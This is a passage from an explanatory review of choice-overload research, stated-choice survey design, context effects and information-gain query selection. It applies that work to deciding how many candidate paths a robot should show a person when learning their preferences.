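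Iyengar and Lepper did measure satisfaction in another experiment, in which 67 people chose from either 6 or 30 chocolates. People with 30 to choose from found choosing more enjoyable, but also more difficult and frustrating. They rated their satisfaction with the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from 6. When the researchers offered a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, 12% of the people who had seen 30 chocolates took it, compared with 48% of those who had seen 6.

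In a third study, people who had more essay topics to choose from wrote worse essays. This result is more relevant to a robot designer because it shows how well people did a task. But most of the work on an essay comes after choosing the topic, so the essays may have been worse because people were less motivated rather than because they chose a bad topic.

### Why more options might be harder

The simplest explanation is that larger sets take more work to compare. Comparing every jam with every other takes 15 comparisons for 6 jams and 276 for 24. A shopper who keeps a current favourite and compares each new jam with it needs 5 comparisons for 6 jams and 23 for 24. The best options also tend to be closer in appeal in a large set, so the last few comparisons are the hardest. For four paths, the same two methods take 6 and 3 comparisons, while two paths need only one.

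Another explanation is regret. The more options there are, the better the runner-up is likely to be, and the easier it is to imagine having chosen wrongly. People who expect to regret their choice may put off choosing. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes an experiment on the shopping site Alibaba in which purchases peaked when a message recommended two products. The researchers suspect that anticipated regret contributed to the drop in purchases when messages recommended more than two.

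Large sets may also raise expectations. Someone choosing from 30 chocolates may expect to find a perfect one, and be disappointed by a chocolate that would have seemed fine in a box of 6.

Regret and disappointment probably matter less when someone is teaching a robot. One answer rarely determines how the robot will behave, because later answers can outweigh it. A person who is disappointed with the best path on the screen can still identify it correctly. The effort of comparing paths is a more direct problem, because people who skip some of it may pick the wrong path.

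### An average effect near zero

Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket, with 504 shoppers instead of the original 249, and found practically no difference between offering 6 jams and 24. Scheibehenne ran three such replications, with 850 participants in total, for the doctoral dissertation *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, and none showed that effect. Rainer Greifeneder repeated the chocolate experiment and also found no difference. The procedures differed slightly from the originals. Culture is unlikely to explain the different results, because closely matched experiments in Germany and the United States had similar outcomes.

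With Peter Todd, the two then combined every experiment they could find, published or not. This gave them 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants, who had chosen among things as varied as jelly beans, mobile phones and dating partners. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large sets had 34. To put all the results on one scale, Scheibehenne and colleagues used a standard measure of effect size:

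$$d = \frac{\text{average with few options} - \text{average with many options}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A positive number means overload, and a negative number means people did better with more options. The jam study had an effect of 0.77 and the chocolate study 0.88, both large. The average across all 63 comparisons was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.35 across experiments. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of them lie between −0.33 and 0.37. A few extreme results accounted for most of this excess variation. When the researchers dropped the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at zero, and chance could explain most of the remaining variation.

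Published experiments were more likely to show overload than unpublished ones, and older experiments more likely than recent ones. Both patterns suggest that journals favoured the surprising result. *Set Size and Donation Behavior* (2022) recounts that Simonsohn and colleagues tested the same data in another way in 2014. They looked at how far the positive results were past the threshold for statistical significance. A real effect tends to produce many results well past it, while selective reporting tends to produce results that only just reach it. They concluded that the positive findings, taken together, were not good evidence of overload.

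The average of 0.02 mostly reflects whether people chose anything or how satisfied they were with their choice, not how hard they found it. Scheibehenne and colleagues note that, across studies, the number of options consistently affects how difficult people say the choice was. The people with 30 chocolates, for instance, found choosing harder even though they enjoyed it more. Difficulty ratings are more relevant to a robot designer worried about burdening people, and they support the claim that large sets are more demanding.

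### When overload appears

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found more support for choice overload. They analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and identified four factors that make overload more likely: a complex set of options, a difficult task, uncertain preferences and a goal of keeping effort low. Once they allowed for these factors, the overall effect was statistically significant. They had already criticised the 2010 analysis in the same journal issue that published it, and Scheibehenne's group responded in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*.

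The two analyses are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because an average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. The 2010 analysis includes several experiments that compared the same small and large sets under different conditions:

| Options | Set sizes | Condition with little or no overload | Condition with overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | 4 and 16 | People with a clear ideal: −0.36 | People without one: 0.72 |
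| Coffees | 5 and 50 | People familiar with coffee: 0.09 | People less familiar: 0.64 |
| Pencils | 6 and 30 | One attribute per pencil: −0.12 | Six attributes: 0.81 |
| MP3 players | 6 and 30 | Four attributes per player: −0.28 | Nine attributes: 0.54 |
| Chocolates | 6 and 30 | No time pressure: 0.08 | Time pressure: 1.21 |

Each figure comes from fewer than 100 people, and each time-pressure figure from only 21, so the exact sizes are unreliable, but the pattern is still informative. People coped well with 30 pencils when they had one attribute to consider and badly when they had six.

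Scheibehenne and colleagues agreed that people with clear preferences or expertise benefit from more options, but they found no set of conditions that reliably produces overload. Chernev's group identified its four factors by looking back at earlier results, which is a weaker test than running new experiments. In 2018, McShane and Böckenholt reanalyzed the 2015 data and found that the results depend on what researchers measure. When the four factors are low, larger sets help on some measures and make no difference on others. The results varied most for choice deferral, which means putting off the choice or not choosing at all.

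*Set Size and Donation Behavior* reports a new test with predictions registered in advance. Each of 501 people received a bonus of £0.25 and could keep it or donate it to one of the charities on the screen, which showed between 2 and 80. 63% donated, and the number of charities made no difference, even for people without strong preferences among causes.

The 'charity study' design may have hidden some overload. The researchers picked the charities at random from five causes, so a person who saw only two had a 64% chance of not seeing any from their favourite cause. With 20 charities, that chance was 0.5%. This advantage of larger sets could have offset any extra difficulty. Larger sets of robot paths could have the same advantage, since some Waterloo participants were frustrated by pairs in which they disliked something about both paths. The charity task was also fairly easy, with little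 information about each option and no time limit.

*Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (2025) found that people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more likely to do one, and more satisfied with their decision, than people offered a single exercise. Overload may still occur in some settings. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* (2026) used brain and eye-tracking measurements with sets of 6 to 24 options, and concluded that making the choice less demanding didn't relieve overload. In one of its two experiments, however, the less demanding sets were the ones whose options were more attractive. Chernev's group considers attractive options harder to choose between, so its findings are difficult to compare with those of the 2026 paper.

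### Robot paths and the four factors

The main reason to ask people to compare paths is that their preferences are uncertain. Few people know how many seconds they would give up to keep a robot off a walkway, and nearly all the Waterloo participants relaxed at least one of their own rules once they saw what they had to give up to follow them. The paths are usually unfamiliar too. A warehouse supervisor might have firm views about where robots should drive, but most participants in robot studies have no such experience. Showing the preferred path again reduces the unfamiliarity, and people may have clearer preferences after answering several questions.

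The sets are also complex because the robot asks about trade-offs. A choice is easy when one option is clearly the best, however many others there are, but the robot can predict the answer and has little reason to ask. In the delivery example, the faster a path is, the more often it crosses the walkway, so none of the four is best in every respect.

How hard the task is depends heavily on how the robot presents the paths. Someone may have to weigh travel time, crossings, speed limits and forbidden areas at once, much like the people who had to consider six attributes for each pencil. *Set Size and Donation Behavior* reports that Chernev and colleagues (2015) also count time limits and having to justify a choice as sources of difficulty. In the Waterloo study, people were asked to explain their choice in every third round. Other research suggests that options are harder to process as pictures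 than as text, so videos and maps could make the comparison harder, although a route would be very hard to describe in words.

The person's goal is harder to judge. Someone who will work alongside the robot for years has a reason to choose carefully, while a paid participant on the fifteenth question may just want to finish. The wording of the question may also matter. In an experiment with 10 or 50 kinds of jelly bean, people showed signs of overload when they picked a favourite and then decided whether to buy it, but not when they decided whether to buy before picking. Gao and Simonson, who ran the experiment, suggested that picking first makes people focus on small differences between options. A robot that asks for the best path is also asking people to pick a favourite.

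Most of these factors point towards overload, so it would probably be a mistake to show someone 24 robot paths at once.

### From jam to two or four paths

A robot designer is usually deciding whether to show people two paths or perhaps four, and hardly any of this research covers such small sets. The smallest "large" set among the 63 comparisons in the 2010 analysis had 10 options. Only one comparison used a small set of two, testing a choice of two charities against a choice of 30. The result slightly favoured the 30, with an effect of −0.31, but only 60 people took part and the difference could easily be due to chance.

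Four options would count as a small set in most of these experiments. The chocolate experiment that tested whether people had a clear ideal used four as its small set, and the 2026 brain and eye-tracking study used six as a size below the point where overload usually begins. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no sign that overload grew steadily with the size of the large set, so nobody can extrapolate from the jam result to the effect of going from two options to four.

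Comparing paths also involves much less information. Early researchers on information overload measured the amount of information by multiplying the number of options by the number of attributes. Thirty MP3 players with nine attributes each give 270 pieces of information, and even the small set of six gives 54. Four paths with five features each give 20, and two paths give 10. Later measures give more weight to the number of attributes than to the number of options, which suggests that showing fewer features could help more than showing fewer paths.

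A shopper can also leave without buying, and much of the evidence for overload comes from people doing so. A robot's question normally requires an answer, so a person who feels overloaded may instead answer carelessly, take longer or abandon the session. Jam sales would not measure these effects. The robot also asks repeatedly, so a little extra effort per question could add up over 20 questions, which a single shopping trip would not reveal.

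The outcomes that matter are also different. Someone can be delighted with the second-best chocolate, but if they choose the second-best path, the robot learns something false about their preferences. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite research in which people with more information made less informed choices, which is more relevant to a robot's designer than findings about satisfaction or sales.

People often cope with large sets by taking shortcuts, such as accepting the first option that seems good enough or ruling out every option with a particular unwanted attribute. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that these shortcuts could explain why overload often does not appear. They save a shopper effort with little harm to the choice, but they can lead a robot to infer the wrong preferences.

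For the person who considers one walkway crossing as bad as 30 extra seconds, paths A, B, C and D are equivalent to 110, 100, 125 and 145 seconds, so B is the best. If this person looks at the paths in order and accepts the first one below 115 seconds, they will choose A. A robot that assumes they chose the best path will conclude that they consider a crossing as bad as 15 to 20 extra seconds, instead of 30.

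The same shortcut would produce the wrong answer even if the robot had shown only A and B. The robot would conclude that a crossing is worth less than 20 seconds, which is just as wrong but less specific. Pairs would lead to fewer such errors only if people took the shortcut less often with two paths than with four. That seems likely, since comparing two paths properly takes little extra work, but we can't infer the size of the difference from shoppers choosing among dozens of jams.

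## Experiments that compare two options with three or more

In *Task Complexity and Contingent Processing in Decision Making* (1976), the psychologist John Payne tested whether people take more shortcuts when they have more options. Participants chose an apartment from a set of 2, 6 or 12. They uncovered facts such as the rent one at a time and thought aloud, so Payne could see how they decided. With two apartments, people tended to look up the same facts about both and weigh good points against bad ones. With 6 or 12, they tended to reject apartments, often over a single bad feature, without looking up their other features.

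Payne's participants were choosing somewhere to live, and most later experiments studied shoppers. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*, a study of experienced bank loan officers, likewise summarizes the earlier findings as showing that, as the number of options or features grows, people tend to discard any option that falls short on one feature, however good it is on the others.

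This can mislead a robot because its cost function assumes full weighing, in which enough saved time can always make up for a crossing. Suppose a person considers each crossing of a walkway as bad as 18 extra seconds. The robot shows path A, which takes 80 seconds and has one crossing, and path B, which takes 140 seconds and has none. If the person weighs time and crossings together, they compare 98 seconds with 140 and pick A. Now suppose the screen also shows paths C and D, which are faster but have two and three crossings. To simplify the choice, the person discards every path with a crossing, which leaves B. The robot concludes that a crossing is as bad as more than 60 extra seconds, over three times the true figure.

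The choice model allows for mistakes, but not for those caused by a shortcut like this. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives a person with a weight of 18 less than a 1% chance of picking the 140-second path from the four. The robot therefore treats the answer as strong evidence that the weight is much higher. If the person uses the same shortcut next time, the new answer will seem to confirm the first.

The harm may be smaller in practice. Some of Payne's participants used elimination only to narrow the choice to a few apartments, then weighed those carefully, and a person who does this will often still find the best path. Someone else may want no crossings, however good the path is otherwise. Discarding paths with crossings then reflects that person's preference accurately, and a weighted sum describes it badly in any question format. Payne also tested no set sizes between two and six, so the experiment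 doesn't show what people do with three or four options.

People seem to adjust quickly when the number of options changes. Meißner, Oppewal and Huber (2020), in *Surprising adaptivity to set size changes in multi-attribute repeated choice tasks*, tracked eye movements over eight choices in which the sets grew, shrank or stayed the same size. People adjusted how much they looked at and how much they filtered out almost fully and almost at once. The only habit that persisted as sets grew was comparing the options one feature at a time. A robot could probably mix pairs with larger sets without people needing long to adjust, but practice with pairs may not keep them weighing everything when they see more paths.

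### Answer noise in surveys

Surveys in transport and environmental economics offer people a number of options closer to the number that robots offer. In a stated-choice survey, people choose between imaginary options, such as trips with different times and fares, and researchers fit the same logit formula that robots use. They can then estimate $\beta$ separately for people who saw different numbers of options, which is the measurement needed to make the case for pairs.

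Many of these researchers report noise instead of $\beta$. The logit formula is equivalent to assuming that people choose the lowest cost after adding a random error to each one, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\pi}{\beta\sqrt{6}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a person's impression of each path's cost is typically off by about 13 seconds. Halving $\beta$ doubles the error to about 26 seconds.

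The number of options affects the noise in people's choices. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, varied the number of options, the number of attributes, the number of levels each attribute could take, the range of those levels, and the number of questions in a travel survey. All five changed how consistently people chose. Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015), in *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, used a similar design and also found that all five mattered. Their respondents were more likely to abandon the survey when it had more questions, more attributes or five options per question.

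But adding options can also reduce noise. *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (DeShazo and Fermo, 2002) found that noise first fell and then rose as options were added, according to a later review of the evidence in *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions* (Weng, Morrison and colleagues, 2017). One possible reason is that a slightly larger set is more likely to include something the respondent clearly wants, which makes choosing easier until the work of comparing options outweighs that benefit. *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?* (Chung, Boyer and Han, 2011) found that answers were most consistent with five options and six questions. *Effects of stated choice design dimensions on model estimates*, a British study, found that complexity mattered somewhat less than its researchers had expected. These results don't support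 a $\beta$ that falls steadily as the number of options rises from two.

How close the options are may matter as much as how many there are. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, measured the complexity of a choice by its entropy, which combines both:

$$H = -\sum_i P(i) \ln P(i)$$

Here $P(i)$ is the predicted probability of choosing option $i$. Entropy is zero when one option is certain to be chosen and highest when all are equally likely, at 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four. For the four delivery paths, entropy is 0.81 for a person with a weight of 30, who has a clear favourite, and 1.32 for a person with a weight of 18, who finds the paths nearly equal. When the second person chooses between only A and B, entropy is 0.69, so by this measure a near-tie between two paths can be almost as complex as a choice among four with a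 clear favourite. A robot that looks for informative questions will often ask about near-ties.

Swait and Adamowicz applied the measure to ten data sets, including records of yogurt purchases and surveys about moose hunting sites and orange juice. In four of them, noise rose with complexity and then fell. In another four it only fell, and in the other two, complexity had no clear effect. Noise may fall because people try harder when a choice looks difficult, or because the options are so similar that there is less to misjudge. Several published articles correctly cite this work as evidence that complexity affects choice, but it provides little evidence about pairs because the sets had three to nine options. Each survey also kept the number of options fixed, so differences in complexity within a survey came from how close the options were.

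These results are also hard to apply to robots because surveys pool many people, and differences in what respondents want look much like careless answers. Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge that some of what they measured as noise might be variation in taste. A robot learning from one person doesn't have this problem, so extra options could affect its $\beta$ differently.

### Two options against three

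In *The impact of offering two versus three alternatives in choice modelling experiments*, Rolfe and Bennett (2009) gave two groups questionnaires that differed only in whether each question had two options or three. The answers from the three-option group produced more robust models, partly because people with two options tended to give the same answer every time, whatever the attributes were. Rolfe and Bennett concluded that offering more than two options may be better when one of them is to keep things as they are.

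The Waterloo system has this structure whenever it repeats the current best path. Someone who always clicks "keep the current path" gives the robot a long series of answers that look like informed judgments. Nearly all the Waterloo participants accepted an alternative at least once, but they may still have answered other questions by habit.

Weng and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for a robot designer, because it covers two, three and four options and includes questions about difficulty. They asked 1,827 residents of New South Wales about restoring the Macquarie Marshes, a shrinking wetland. Each option listed the wetland's area, how often waterbirds would breed, the number of endangered and protected bird species, the number of irrigation jobs and the cost to the household. Everyone answered eight questions, each offering the current situation plus one, two or three alternatives,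 depending on the group.

| Options shown, including the current situation | Kept the current situation | Expected if people chose at random | Found it hard to pick | Found the information confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 50% | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 28% | 33% | 17% | 15% |
| 4 | 37% | 25% | 16% | 16% |

More people found it hard to pick from three options than from two, which supports Wilde and colleagues' claim that larger choices are more demanding. But the increase was only five people in a hundred, and adding a fourth option did not raise it further. Respondents also gave a single yes-or-no judgment about the whole survey, which could miss a small increase in effort on every question.

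The pattern in the second column is harder to explain. People kept the current situation much less often with three options than with two, which would make sense if the extra option gave more of them something they wanted. Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues, in *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments*, also found that people kept the current situation less often as options were added. In the wetland survey, though, the figure rose again with four options, to well above the random level. Some respondents may have been avoiding a choice that had become too complicated. People given four options were more likely to keep the current situation when more of the attributes differed across several options, which fits this explanation.

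Most designers will care more about whether the learned weights are right. Economists use fitted weights to calculate willingness to pay, which is the weight of an attribute divided by the weight of cost. The crossing weight in the delivery example is the same kind of ratio, with seconds in place of dollars. Weng and colleagues found no significant difference in willingness to pay between the three groups. Caussade and colleagues found no systematic effect on willingness to pay either, and Meyerhoff and colleagues found that correcting for differences in noise left it about the same. If this carries over to robots, adding a third or fourth path may make answers more or less noisy without biasing the weights the robot eventually learns.

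Not everyone has found this. Hensher (2004), in *Identifying the Influence of Stated Choice Design Dimensionality on Willingness to Pay*, surveyed car commuters in Sydney and found that they put a higher value on saving time when the questions contained more information. The amount of information depended on the number of attributes as well as options, so the extra options may not have been responsible. *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* reports that complexity and the time people take to decide affect their strategy and estimated preferences as well as the noise in their answers. A change in estimated preferences would be a more serious problem than noise, because a robot can handle noisier answers by using a lower $\beta$ and asking more questions, but more questions won't correct weights that shift with the format.

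Economists also prefer pairs because they give people no reason to vote tactically. If a survey works like a vote on public policy, a respondent facing three options may abandon a favourite that seems sure to lose and back their second choice. Weng and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Collins and Vossler in which people knew what each option was worth to them, and strayed from their best option more often with three options than with two. Some of those people may have been voting tactically, so the extra departures were not necessarily mistakes. This concern doesn't apply when one person teaches a robot, because there are no other voters, but it would apply to a warehouse robot that learned from a whole crew with conflicting wishes.

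### When a third path changes the choice between two

A third path can also change which of the first two a person prefers. Under the logit formula, this is impossible. The other paths appear only in the denominator, which cancels out when we compare two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = e^{\beta (C_A - C_B)}$$

The person with a weight of 30 is 2.7 times as likely to pick B as A, whether the screen shows two paths or four. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

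People's preference between two options, A and B, often changes when a third is added. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) describes three well-documented effects. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, makes B more popular. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new one makes it the middle choice. In the similarity effect, a new option draws more people away from the option it resembles than from the others.

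Suppose someone considers a crossing exactly as bad as 20 extra seconds. Path A (80 seconds, one crossing) and path B (100 seconds, no crossings) then both count as 100 seconds, so the person picks each half the time. The robot adds path E (115 seconds, no crossings). E is worse than B, which is quicker and just as safe, but it has fewer crossings than A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula predicts 45% for A, 45% for B and 10% for E.

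If the attraction effect instead makes B 1.5 times as likely as A, a robot that asks many such questions will put the difference down to cost. It will work out that A must cost about 4 seconds more than B, and that a crossing is therefore worth 24 seconds. Now replace E with path C, which takes 65 seconds and crosses twice. This makes A the middle path. If the compromise effect makes A 1.5 times as likely as B, the robot will estimate 16 seconds. The person's preferences are the same in both cases, and only the third path has changed. (The figure of 1.5 is invented, and the real effects could be larger or smaller.)

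A near-copy can mislead the robot too. If the options include a path almost identical to A, the person may still pick B half the time, and A and the near-copy a quarter of the time each. B is then chosen twice as often as A, so the robot infers that a crossing is worth about 27 seconds. Software that generates paths can easily produce near-copies, for example two routes that pass a shelf on opposite sides.

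How much these effects matter for robots depends partly on how the paths are shown. According to *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023), the attraction effect is large when people see attributes as numbers or as graphs of numbers, but researchers have very rarely found it with pictures of physical objects or the objects themselves. A weaker effect appears when people judge the sizes of shapes. A screen that lists each path's duration and broken rules, like the one in the Waterloo study, is therefore more likely to produce the effect than a video of a moving arm.

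The attraction effect is also fairly easy to avoid, because it needs a path that nobody should pick and a robot has little reason to show one. The compromise effect is harder to avoid. If three paths trade time against crossings and none is worse than another on both, one is always in the middle. Larger sets change the effect in ways that are hard to predict. In nine studies with 9,671 people, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people picked objectively more extreme options from larger sets, because a larger set often has several options near each end and no single one stands out. There is less evidence on sets of four or more, because most experiments on a misleading extra option use exactly three options, as Stanley and Wedell (2024) point out in *Impact of choice set complexity on decoy effects*.

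This seems a better argument for pairs than the one about effort, at least for small sets, because it is based on a specific error in the standard formula and doesn't depend on people finding three paths tiring. A designer who wants larger sets could switch to a choice model that allows for context, but the robot would then have to learn more unknowns from the same few answers. Context can affect choices between pairs too, since people may remember paths from earlier questions.

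### Circular answers and familiar paths

Pairwise answers can violate the standard model as well. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which the chance of winning rose in small steps while the prize shrank. Between neighbouring gambles, some people consistently chose the bigger prize because the chances looked almost the same. But they chose the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series, where the difference in chances was obvious, so their preferences formed a cycle. Tversky had selected eight participants from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to this in an earlier session, so the experiment shows that such cycles occur, but not how common they are.

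The same thing could happen with robot paths. Suppose a person ignores time differences of less than 15 seconds and then prefers fewer crossings.

| Path | Seconds | Crossings |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 3 |
| Y | 72 | 2 |
| Z | 84 | 1 |

Y beats X and Z beats Y because the times in each pair differ by only 12 seconds, which is too little to notice. But Z is 24 seconds slower than X, which is enough to notice, so X beats Z. No single weight fits all three answers, because the first two imply that a crossing is worth more than 12 seconds and the third implies that it is worth less.

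The circles discussed earlier came from random slips, which repeating the questions could expose, but a person who follows this rule will give the same three answers every time. The robot's conclusion then depends on which pairs it asks about. If it asks about X and Y, and then about Y and Z, it will settle on Z and may never find out that the person prefers X to Z. Showing all three together would force the person to choose one, though perhaps by another shortcut.

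Memory may also contribute to inconsistent choices. Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021) investigated whether people contradict themselves partly because they imperfectly remember information relevant to the choice. A long series of pairs spreads that information over many screens. Repeating the current best path, as the Waterloo system does, gives people less to remember.

But repeating a path may also give it an unfair advantage because it is familiar. Suppose the robot shows path A again alongside a new path B, and the person considers a crossing as bad as 22 extra seconds. A then counts as 102 seconds and B as 100, so B is slightly better. If familiarity makes A feel 5 seconds shorter, the person chooses A, and the robot wrongly concludes that they consider a crossing less bad than 20 extra seconds.

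Economists have often found that people favour the current situation for reasons the listed attributes don't explain. But in all three of Weng and colleagues' groups, people leaned towards change even after the researchers accounted for the attributes. Leaving a wetland unchanged also differs from keeping a path one has already chosen, because a person may stick with their own choice to seem consistent.

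A robot could borrow the economists' correction, which is to add one more unknown to the formula. With a familiarity bonus of $b$ seconds for the current path, the probability of switching from A to B becomes

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (C_A - b - C_B)}}$$

The robot then estimates $b$ along with the weights. To tell them apart, it needs some questions in which the current path has more crossings than the new one and others in which it has fewer. In the Waterloo system's first comparisons, the current path obeys every rule, so the robot cannot tell whether a person who chooses it cares about the rules or simply likes the familiar path.

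## How much a robot learns from two, four or more paths

A third or fourth path is worth showing if the robot learns enough from it to justify the person's extra effort. Researchers measure this learning in bits. One bit is what a robot learns from a reliable yes-or-no answer when it considered both answers equally likely, so a pairwise comparison can teach it at most one bit, and most teach it less. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that a popular rule for choosing pairs could give its highest score to a question that teaches the robot nothing.

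### Unpredictable answers and informative ones

That rule is volume removal. Suppose a robot gives crossing weights of 10 and 30 equal probability, as in the first section. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each weight by the chance that a person with that weight would have answered that way. The results total less than one, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The robot then scales the results so that they total one. Under this rule, the robot asks the question with the largest expected shortfall.

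For a pair, the expected shortfall is largest, at one half, when the robot considers both answers equally likely. A robot has no reason to ask a question if it can predict the answer, but it also can't predict which of two identical paths a person will pick. Either answer then halves the probability of every weight, and scaling up returns the robot to exactly what it believed before, so the robot learns nothing. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a set of identical paths always gets the highest possible score. For $k$ paths that score is $1 - 1/k$, so four copies of one path would score 0.75, while no pair can score more than 0.5. A designer therefore can't use the rule to decide how many paths to show.

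In practice, robots seldom asked about identical paths, because the search for the highest score is difficult and often ends at a lower one. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked only for this reason. Nearly identical paths are a more realistic problem. A robot that knows only that its speed should be between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1, which few people could tell apart. *APReL* notes that volume removal often produces very similar paths.

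Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which is the uncertainty of the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{weights})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, calculated as in the previous section but with base-2 logarithms, so the result is in bits. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is high when people would be close to guessing, whatever their weights. The difference equals the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights.

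The delivery paths show how the two rules differ. In the table, $\beta = 0.1$ and weights of 10 and 30 are equally likely.

| Paths shown | Chance of picking the first if $w = 10$ | Chance of picking the first if $w = 30$ | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and a copy of A | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| B and A | 27% | 73% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B and D | 18% | 99% | 0.49 | 0.59 |

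The three questions are almost equally good by volume removal, with the comparison of B and D slightly the worst. That comparison is clearly the best by information gain. B and D differ by 45 seconds and three crossings, so a person with either weight has a clear favourite. Information gain favours easy questions without a separate bonus for them, because a person who is guessing can't tell the robot much.

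Showing more paths can reduce the information gain. If the robot showed all four delivery paths and asked for the best, it would gain 0.44 bits, less than from B and D alone, even with the same $\beta$. People with a weight of 10 would choose path A 21% of the time and people with a weight of 30 would choose it 25% of the time, so the robot would learn almost nothing from that choice. The extra answers are also of little use because the robot has only two possible weights to tell apart.

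### Tests of the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car on a highway, a machine that tosses an object into baskets, and a one-armed Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. For each task they simulated 100 people with random weights, and every question offered two paths. The robot learned the weights faster with information gain in all four tasks. The simulated people also picked the worse path less often, an average of 2.8 to 3.5 times, depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 times under volume removal.

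The simulated people followed the same logit formula that the robot used to predict which questions would be easy, so the researchers also needed to test real people. Fifteen participants answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each task had 30 pairwise comparisons, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order. After every comparison, participants rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

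Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the driving and tossing tasks, they reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of those two tasks, they watched one motion planned with each set of learned weights, and on average they preferred the one planned with the information-gain weights.

Participants in the study saw only two paths at a time, so the study can't show whether pairs are easier to compare than larger sets. It does show that some pairs are much harder than others, and that the robot's rule for choosing pairs makes a noticeable difference. An experiment that compared well-chosen pairs with badly chosen sets of four, or the reverse, would therefore reveal little about the effect of the number of paths.

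Robots still use information gain to choose pairs, as in a 2026 study by Merker and colleagues, which describes pairwise queries as "a low-effort channel". The 2019 paper claimed that a robot choosing one question at a time by information gain would come close to the best possible sequence of questions. But Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) acknowledged in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that this is not guaranteed when the robot chooses each question based on earlier answers.

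Information gain also works for larger sets. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, used it to choose sets of six paths for people to rank. In a simulated moon-landing task, volume removal did worse than choosing sets at random, while information gain took about 35% fewer rankings than random choice. The reduction was similar when 24 people ranked the landings: the robot learned as much from 9 or 10 rankings with information gain as from 15 with random sets.

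### Bits per answer and per path

A person's answer teaches the robot the most when the person never makes a mistake and the robot considers every possible answer equally likely. In that case, comparing two paths gives the robot 1 bit of information, choosing the best of $k$ paths gives $\log_2 k$ bits, and ranking $k$ paths gives $\log_2 k!$ bits.

| Paths shown | Naming the best: bits | Bits per path viewed | Ranking: bits | Bits per path viewed |
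|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.53 | 2.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.58 | 1.15 |

Choosing the best of four paths gives twice as much information as choosing the better of two, but the person has to look at twice as many paths. Three paths give the most information per path, though only slightly more than two or four. Beyond four, the information per path keeps falling, to 0.38 bits for eight paths. Ranking the paths looks far more efficient, because the person reuses each path in several comparisons.

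These figures are upper limits, and a ranking often supplies much less than its limit. Suppose the robot believes that the crossing weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 25. Path D is best for weights below 10, C between 10 and 15, A between 15 and 20, and B above 20. Each path has a 25% chance of being the best, so naming the best supplies the full 2 bits. But because only one weight is unknown, only 6 of the 24 orders can occur, and they aren't equally likely. Ranking all four paths therefore supplies 2.5 bits instead of 4.58, which is only half a bit more than naming the best.

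Comparing two pairs would teach the robot as much as naming the best of four paths. The robot first shows A and C, which tie at a weight of 15. If the person picks A, the robot next shows A with B, and if the person picks C, it shows C with D. After two answers, the robot knows which of the four paths is best. The person has studied only three, because the robot used the first answer to choose the second question.

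Larger sets have an advantage that the count of bits doesn't measure. Suppose half of a warehouse crew ranks three paths X, Y, Z, the other half ranks them Z, Y, X, and the robot doesn't know who gave which answer. In every pair, each path wins half the time, as it would if everyone answered at random. Full rankings would reveal the two groups, because everyone would put Y in the middle. Myers and colleagues cite a theorem showing that pairs can't always separate mixed preferences like these, however many answers the robot collects. Their guarantee for separating two groups requires rankings of six paths, and they warn that ranking enough paths to separate many groups might take too long. A robot that learns from one person with stable preferences, or that knows who is answering, doesn't have this problem.

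### How the person's time changes the comparison

People spend time on more than looking at paths. A simple model splits the time for one question into three parts:

$$\text{time} = f + kv + mc$$

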